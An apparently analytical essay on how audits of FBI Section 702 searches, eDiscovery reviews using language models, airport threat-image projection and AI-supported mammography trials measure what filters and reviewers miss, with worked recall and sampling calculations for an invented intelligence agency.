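| Searches reviewed | Number | Breaches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as about Americans, April 2024 to April 2025 | 9,089 | 127 | 1.4% |
| Labelled as not about Americans, random sample from May and June 2024 | 498 | 4 | 0.8% |
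| Labelled as not about Americans, 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 10,667 | 149 | 1.4% |

Most of the 127 breaches in the first row were slips. In 37, the user had mistyped the search term, and in 49 the user had not obtained an attorney's approval. The lawyers found too few facts to justify the search in only 18. The last row is more worrying, because in 64 of its 149 breaches the user had searched for an American but labelled the search as something else, and 57 of those searches lacked the required approval. One employee who relied on outdated guidance made more than half of the labelling errors of this kind in the two reviews.

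The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the lawyers' decisions and did not examine individual searches itself. The lawyers could judge whether the written reasons were adequate, but these figures don't show how carefully FBI agents read the search results.

Written reasons can also become a formality. The FBI at first let users choose a justification from a drop-down list. The court doubted that this produced a real statement of facts, and the FBI switched to free text. The inspector general also mentions using machine learning to help users write compliant justifications. Such a tool could prompt an agent to supply a missing fact, or it could produce stock justifications that read well but still lack specific facts.

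### Searches that nobody counted

The audits covered only what the system recorded as a search. The FBI's main system also had a filter that showed users a list of people in contact with a target and let them pick one to see that person's messages. Nobody had treated this as a search, so the system did not require a reason or approval and did not record each use. The Justice Department's lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024 and decided that each use counted as a query under the law.

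Overseers had no access to the FBI's system and have sometimes discovered functions like this filter by watching FBI staff at work. They thought most uses of the filter would have been justified, because each one narrowed an existing search. But they could not check this without records of those uses. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it after rebuilding it to record each use.

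The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) concludes more harshly that the true number of searches for 2024 is probably unknowable and that the reported improvement can't be taken at face value. The Brennan Center campaigns for a warrant requirement, but its point about the count is sound. ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, reports a 98.9% compliance rate in *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). That rate has the same limit, because it covers only searches that the FBI itself identified as being about Americans.

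A similar problem has since come up at other agencies. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court renewed its approval of the programme but objected to filtering tools used by the FBI, the NSA and others. The New York Times reported that the court counts narrowing a foreign target's messages to those of one American as a search for that American, and that agencies must rebuild their tools. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm those details.

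As far as is known, the ruling itself is still secret. The government released the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) about six months after the court issued it. The legal deadline for releasing the 2026 opinion passed in September, and Baratta (2026) reported this almost two weeks later in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*.

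If the newspaper's account is right, the ruling matters a great deal for language models. A model that answers "what did she tell him about Thursday?" also narrows a target's messages to those involving one other person. If picking her name from a list is a search, asking a model about her presumably is too.

### Searches that nobody made

Audits can catch searches that agents should not have run, but they can't detect searches that agents should have run and didn't. Several officials told the inspector general that they were very worried about this, and suggested that staff might be avoiding searches because of the forms, the audits and the fear of punishment, which some called "FISA jail". None of the people interviewed who ran searches admitted to being reluctant themselves, and nobody has studied the cause. Many searches also return nothing, which makes the paperwork harder to justify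 to a busy agent. The number of searches of Americans' data rose again to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The totals don't show whether agents were missing threats before the rise or searching needlessly after it.

### What logs can check

Some of these rules depend on people handling each item carefully, so they weaken when there are more items than people can handle. Others produce a record that an auditor can check later, no matter how tired the analyst was. Most rules have elements of both.

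| Rule | What a log can show | What depends on care |
|---|---|---|
| Delete after five years unless an official extends | Each item's age, who extended it and how quickly they signed | Whether the reason for keeping it is good |
| Mask Americans' names | Each request for a name | Whether a reader or a model has worked the name out |
| Get approval before searching for an American | The term, the user and the approval | Whether the facts justify the search |
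| Cite sources | Whether each statement has a link and whether anyone opened it | Whether the source supports the statement |
| Have a person make the decision | Who approved it and after how long | Whether they formed their own view |

Masking is the hardest of these to preserve with better records, because a model may reveal a name while answering a question about something else. An agency could log every answer and scan it for Americans' names that nobody had asked to unmask, but the scan would still miss a description that identifies someone without naming them.

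The other logs would be more useful, but somebody has to examine them. The FBI unit that audits these searches had three employees and three contractors. Divided among those six people, 9,089 searches a year comes to about six per person each working day. If software ran as many searches as the FBI did in 2021, each auditor would have nearly 2,000 a day to review.

Auditors could then check a random sample. The 498 searches in the table show that the true breach rate was probably between 0.2% and 2%, and a sample of that size would be about as precise for a million searches. But it would miss nearly all the breaches, so one that exposed a particular person's calls would probably go undiscovered. In 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, recommended that the FBI explore machine learning to supplement its manual audits. If the FBI used it, the auditors would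 need to know what the software misses.

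## Safeguards tested in other high-volume review work

Auditors who use software to check searches and analysts who read filtered intercepts both need to know what the software misses. Lawyers, radiologists and airport screeners have the same problem, but people in their fields have found ways to count the misses. They reread what reviewers rejected, track who later falls ill, or plant items whose correct answer they already know.

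### Lawyers who believed they had found 75%

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) followed two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The lawyers needed to find evidence in just under 40,000 documents using STAIRS, a keyword search program from IBM. They wrote 51 requests, which two paralegals turned into searches. Each search continued until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

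Blair and Maron measured recall for 40 of the requests, and it averaged 20%. Precision averaged 79%, so the lawyers received mostly useful documents and had no reason to suspect that they were missing four-fifths of what they needed.

Counting the missed documents was difficult because, for most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant. Blair and Maron therefore took random samples only from parts of the database where they expected many misses. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that their searches had missed them. The rest of the database probably contained more relevant documents, so the 20% recall estimate is a maximum. The study took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

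Many of the misses happened because people used different words for the same thing. The lawyers searched for "accident", but employees who may have been to blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One engineering system appeared under five names, including "wire warp", "Roman circle method" and "air truck", and tracing them took more than 40 hours of searching. Unlike these employees, the man in Lyon might be deliberately hiding from a search program.

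Salton (1986), a pioneer of text retrieval, suggested that weighting search terms better might have improved the results. A language model would probably also connect "difficulty" with "accident", though perhaps not "air truck" with "wire warp". But better search wouldn't have corrected the lawyers' overconfidence, which can arise with any filter whose users see only what it lets through.

### Sampling what people and software rejected

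American lawyers now often check a search by reading a random sample of the documents it rejected, typically 1,000 to 2,400 of them, according to the law firm Sidley. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a drug company objected that this would be expensive but gave no evidence of the cost. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sided with the plaintiffs, who had asked for the sample. The judge remarked that the result is sometimes bad, so "parties and attorneys would rather not know". An intelligence agency has the same incentive to avoid checking what its filter rejected.

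A sample of what the software rejected leaves out documents that people read and wrongly rejected. The same court's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) closes this gap with a sample of 3,000 documents. It takes 500 from those the review accepted, 500 from those people read and rejected, and 2,000 from those the software excluded. An expert on the case then judges all 3,000 without knowing which pile each came from. Multiplying the relevant share of each sample by the size of its pile gives an estimate of recall for the whole process:

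recall = relevant items accepted ÷ (relevant items accepted + relevant items people rejected + relevant items software excluded)

Under the order, 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review but isn't a pass mark. The assessment also depends on whether the missed documents matter or only repeat what the review had already found.

An invented example from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, shows how much the extra samples can change the result. Out of 5 million documents, a review accepts 250,000, people reject 750,000, and software excludes 4 million. A sample of the excluded documents suggests that they include 80,000 relevant ones, which puts recall at a respectable 76%. When the other two piles are sampled as well, recall falls to about 40%, because people had rejected well over 200,000 relevant documents. (The figures in the published table don't quite add up,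 so the exact result could be 37% or 42%.)

### Language models in legal review

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison that showed this error in a real review. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from an archive on the marketing of opioids. In one, a lawyer spent 18 hours instructing a language-model tool called aiR, which then labelled the documents. In the other, 24 people spent 1,123 hours reading documents that older machine-learning software had put in order of likely relevance. An expert separately read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant. The language model had found 88% of these, and the team had found 64%.

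The team had also checked its work in the standard way, by sampling the documents it had set aside, and estimated its recall at 100%.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data, and their figures help explain the discrepancy. The older software had shown reviewers 97% of the relevant documents, and the reviewers then rejected about a third of those, so a check of what the software left out could find almost nothing wrong. The invented agency would make the same mistake if it sampled only the intercepts its filter discarded. The filter loses five important intercepts a day, while analysts read another 28 or 29 and fail to recognise their importance.

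Cormack and Grossman also found that the comparison was uneven, because junior lawyers made the final decision on documents selected by the older software but not on those selected by the language model. When Cormack and Grossman applied the junior lawyers' decisions to the language model's selections too, its recall fell from 88% to 59.5%. In this case, human review after the filter removed nearly a third of the relevant documents the filter had found.

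That loss depends on whose judgment of relevance is used. The expert and the junior lawyers agreed on only 32% of the documents that either considered relevant. In the earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, professional reviewers agreed on 16% to 35%. The junior lawyers may have been careless, or may have understood the question more narrowly than the expert did.

Even the expert changed some of his decisions after Redgrave showed him the model's reasoning on 151 close calls he had marked irrelevant, moving ten to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron objects that nobody checked whether the model's reasoning had corrected the expert's mistakes or only persuaded him, or tested whether it could also lead him to reject documents he had accepted.

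In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues ran another test of aiR, on 1,600 documents from a client's past legal matter. Recall was 89%, similar to that on the opioid documents, but precision was much higher, at 85% compared with 29%.

### What 3,000 discarded calls can show

The invented agency's filter discards 989,906 intercepts a day. Suppose analysts examine a random 3,000 of them and find that none matters. If a share p of the discard pile did matter, the chance of drawing 3,000 useless items in a row would be:

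(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is about one in 1,000. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about one in 1,000 discarded intercepts matters. But that limit still allows about 990 important intercepts among the 989,906 discarded each day, and the true number is 5. The limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

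The empty sample is weak evidence that the filter works at all. If the filter had discarded all 100 important intercepts, a sample of 3,000 would still contain none of them about three times out of four. Reading the sample at two minutes an item would also take 100 hours, more than 60% of the twenty analysts' reading time in a day.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that reading only what a filter passes gives no useful limit on what it misses. Every discarded item could be important, and the items that passed would look the same. They also prove that people must read a number of discarded items proportional to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses they want to rule out, so a cleverer method can't avoid most of this reading.

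A simple random sample would need about 256,000 items to show with 95% confidence that the pile contains fewer than ten important intercepts. An audit that chose each item based on the previous ones would still need about 89,000 items on average to show this 95% of the time when the pile contained nothing important.

Sampling is more useful in a small part of the pile, as Blair and Maron found. If the agency reads a random 3,000 of the 10,000 discarded intercepts that scored just below the cut-off and finds nothing important, it can be 95% confident that the 10,000 contain no more than eight important ones. The sample doesn't cover the other 979,906 discarded intercepts, so it can reveal a badly placed cut-off but not a kind of important message that the filter scores near zero.

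The agency must also use separate samples to adjust the filter and to test it. If analysts find a call the filter missed and engineers adjust the filter to catch it, the adjusted filter will do well on that sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold for the new version only if the agency tests it on a fresh sample.

### False threats in real luggage

Airports avoid the problem of rare threats by using software to project images of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, these fake threats also give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get.

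At one European airport, 728 screeners saw nearly 1.2 million of these inserted threats over four years, and their scores predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that testers tried to carry through the checkpoint. About 100 inserted threats were enough to score one screener fairly reliably, provided that screeners missed more than one in ten on average. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results and using a large collection of threats that represents what screeners are supposed to find.

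Screeners who rated a representative sample of the pictures found visible flaws in 24% and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. A screener who learns to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding knives.

An agency could do the same with seeded test items. Suppose it inserts 200 important calls into the invented stream and the filter passes 190 of them. The best estimate of recall is 95%. The range around it consists of every true recall r at which a result of 190 would not be surprising. The limits are the two solutions of:

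|190 − 200r| = 1.96 × √(200 × r × (1 − r))

The left side is the distance between the actual result and the expected one. The square root is the typical variation due to chance, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. The solutions are 91.0% and 97.3%, so the agency can estimate recall at roughly 91% to 97%.

Two hundred seeded items provide far more information about recall than 3,000 discarded ones because every seeded item matters, while only about one in 198,000 discarded intercepts does. Seeded items can also test the analysts. If the filter passes 190 of the calls to the analysts and they recognise 133, the filter and analysts together have found 66.5%, with a range of about 60% to 73%. Reading the 190 calls takes a little over six hours, or 4% of the day's capacity. Someone also has to produce 200 believable calls in the right dialects and make sure that none of them ends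 up in a real report.

The seeded calls should enter as audio, before any software has processed them, because a seeded transcript would not test whether the speech recogniser misses the word "don't" on a noisy line.

All this depends on the seeded calls resembling the real ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari write that the test items must represent all important items, not just those the filter has already passed. But most of the important calls an agency knows about are ones its filters passed. Suppose half of the real important calls are of a familiar kind and half are of a kind nobody at the agency has thought of, and the filter passes 95% of the first kind and 40% of the second. Its true recall is 67.5%, but a test using only familiar calls will still give 95%.

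The agency can reduce this error by modelling some seeded calls on cases it learned about from other sources, such as a captured phone, an informant or a discard sample, but it can't imitate a code it has never encountered.

### One radiologist or two

In many countries two radiologists independently read every mammogram, because each misses some cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which double reading detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers. Many programmes lack the radiologists to continue double reading, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

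The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could be used to select which mammograms need two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or a system in which AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The radiologists also used the software as an aid in detecting cancers.

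Misses showed up as interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed before the next screening or within two years in women whose screening had been clear. The figures for detection and workload come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| Measure | Two radiologists | AI decides on one or two |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
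| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Number of readings | Standard | 44.2% fewer |

Some articles still quote 6.1 and 5.1 cancers per 1,000. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes clear that these figures come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

The rule sent about 90% of scans to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The average number of readings per scan therefore fell from two to 1.1, a 45% reduction.

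AusDoc's headline is too strong. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the AI system was no more than 20% worse, and it did. The increase in the share of cancers found at screening is less likely to be due to chance.

Results from other countries were similar. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and about the same share of women in each group were called back for more tests. With AI, Denmark's programme found more cancers, raised fewer false alarms and cut the reading workload by a third. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

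In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, even those the AI scored 1, so a mistaken score could only deprive a woman of a second reader. Most intercepts, by contrast, never get a human reader. The trial therefore supports using a model to divide attention among items that people will read anyway, but it isn't evidence that a model can safely decide what nobody reads. The results also don't show how much of the benefit came from the routing and how much from the detection support.

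### Where a second reading is worth the time

A machine can be the second reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, one radiologist working with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. That difference could be due to chance, but the result was good enough to rule out a meaningful loss. The trial also tested AI as a third reader, and this did better than two radiologists alone. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, and any scan it scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if both radiologists had passed it.

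That design protected the radiologists' independence, as recording a judgement before seeing any advice does. It also showed the AI's finding to people who could overrule it. A second analyst who reads the same faulty transcript as the first, instead of listening to the recording, is much less independent.

In an overloaded agency, reading one item twice means leaving another unread. Suppose analysts recognise 70% of the important items they read. A second analyst whose errors are unrelated to the first's would find 70% of the 30% that the first missed, or 21 more out of every 100. The same analyst could find 70 out of every 100 important items that nobody has read. A second reading is therefore the better use of time only if the item is at least 3.3 times as likely to matter as the best unread one. The ratio must be higher if the two analysts tend to make the same mistakes.

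This supports routing, in which the software's score decides how much human attention each item gets. MASAI sent the riskiest scans to two readers. Routing by uncertainty instead sends people the items with the least certain scores. Redgrave's expert changed his mind in 16 of 151 close calls, so a second look at doubtful items can be worthwhile, although it isn't certain that his new answers were better.

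Routing requires finely graded, accurate scores. According to Cormack and Grossman, aiR's labels allowed only two workable cut-offs, and users had no principled way to choose between them. Cormack and Grossman's own older method learned from 2,000 human decisions, performed about as well as aiR, and estimated how many relevant documents each possible cut-off would find. An agency needs such an estimate to match its filter to the number of analysts on duty, and the newest tool may not provide one.

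Reviewers who check only the items the model marks as uncertain will also miss the mistakes it makes confidently, as it might with the sisters' call about surgery. To find those, the agency could have linguists check a random sample of the items marked as certain.

### Limits on items per reviewer

In the airport studies described earlier, detection fell during a session only when bags came quickly. Under a high workload, it can start to fall after ten minutes, according to CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security. A limit on pace therefore has more support than Europe's 20-minute limit on screening time.

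At two minutes an item, the invented agency would limit each analyst to 240 items a day. The evidence that a limit would help is indirect, because these studies compared fast and slow conditions and did not test a fixed maximum. The limit would also leave more than half of the daily items unread, but managers could see the backlog and hire more analysts or make the filter stricter. Without a limit, analysts might skim to keep up, which would hide the shortage because every item would still count as reviewed.

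A limit on each reader's workload works best when combined with a way to reduce the total load. MASAI cut the number of readings by 44% without requiring anyone to read faster. If an agency limits each analyst's work but keeps its filter unchanged, the misses will come from reports no one reads instead of from careless reading.

### Opponents who adapt, unknown answers and urgent threats

Intelligence officers can fairly object that their work differs from radiology and legal document review. Their targets may change their behaviour to avoid detection, which tumours don't do. Intelligence officers also have no court to settle which documents are relevant, and people can die if a review takes another day.

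Smugglers adapt, so airports already face part of this problem. When an opponent adopts a new code, an agency's old seeded calls become a poor guide to what the filter will catch next. A filter with 95% recall on last year's methods may have much lower recall on this year's. People who learn what scores low can also get around routing by making their calls sound dull. Seeded calls can still show when the agency's own system has broken. If a filter passed 190 of 200 seeded calls before a software update and passes 150 of the same calls afterwards, the update has made the filter worse, whatever opponents are doing. Opponents can't predict which discarded calls a random sample will include, but at the invented base rate the sample will almost certainly miss theirs anyway.

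An agency can't run a trial like MASAI for most intelligence questions because it doesn't know the right answers. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent, but a discarded call about a plot that was later abandoned may never be noticed. Routing calls based on predictions of what people intend fails for the same reason, since the agency often can't check those predictions. Seeded calls avoid this problem because the agency wrote them and knows the right answers.

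Discard sampling still works, but less well. An analyst can judge whether a colleague should have seen a call without knowing how events turned out, but will sometimes be wrong. If analysts recognise only 70% of the important calls in the sample of 3,000, the limit of about 990 missed intercepts a day rises to about 1,400.

Delay is mainly a drawback of second readers, joint discussions and strict daily limits. When a call suggests an attack within the hour, an agency should not wait for a second linguist before sending a warning. It can mark the warning as unconfirmed, have the call read again afterwards and withdraw the warning if necessary. The same shortcut is poorly suited to a missile strike, which can't be undone, especially a strike on a building that has been on file for years. Seeding and discard sampling take up analysts' time but don't delay any particular item.

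Privacy is another difference, and it matters most for discard sampling. A company's lawyers can read a sample of its rejected documents because a court has ordered it. An agency that samples 3,000 discarded calls a day would listen to more than a million a year, nearly all of them between people of no intelligence interest. It would also have to retrieve those calls before the system deletes them. Seeded calls don't intrude on anyone, because the speakers can be the agency's own staff.
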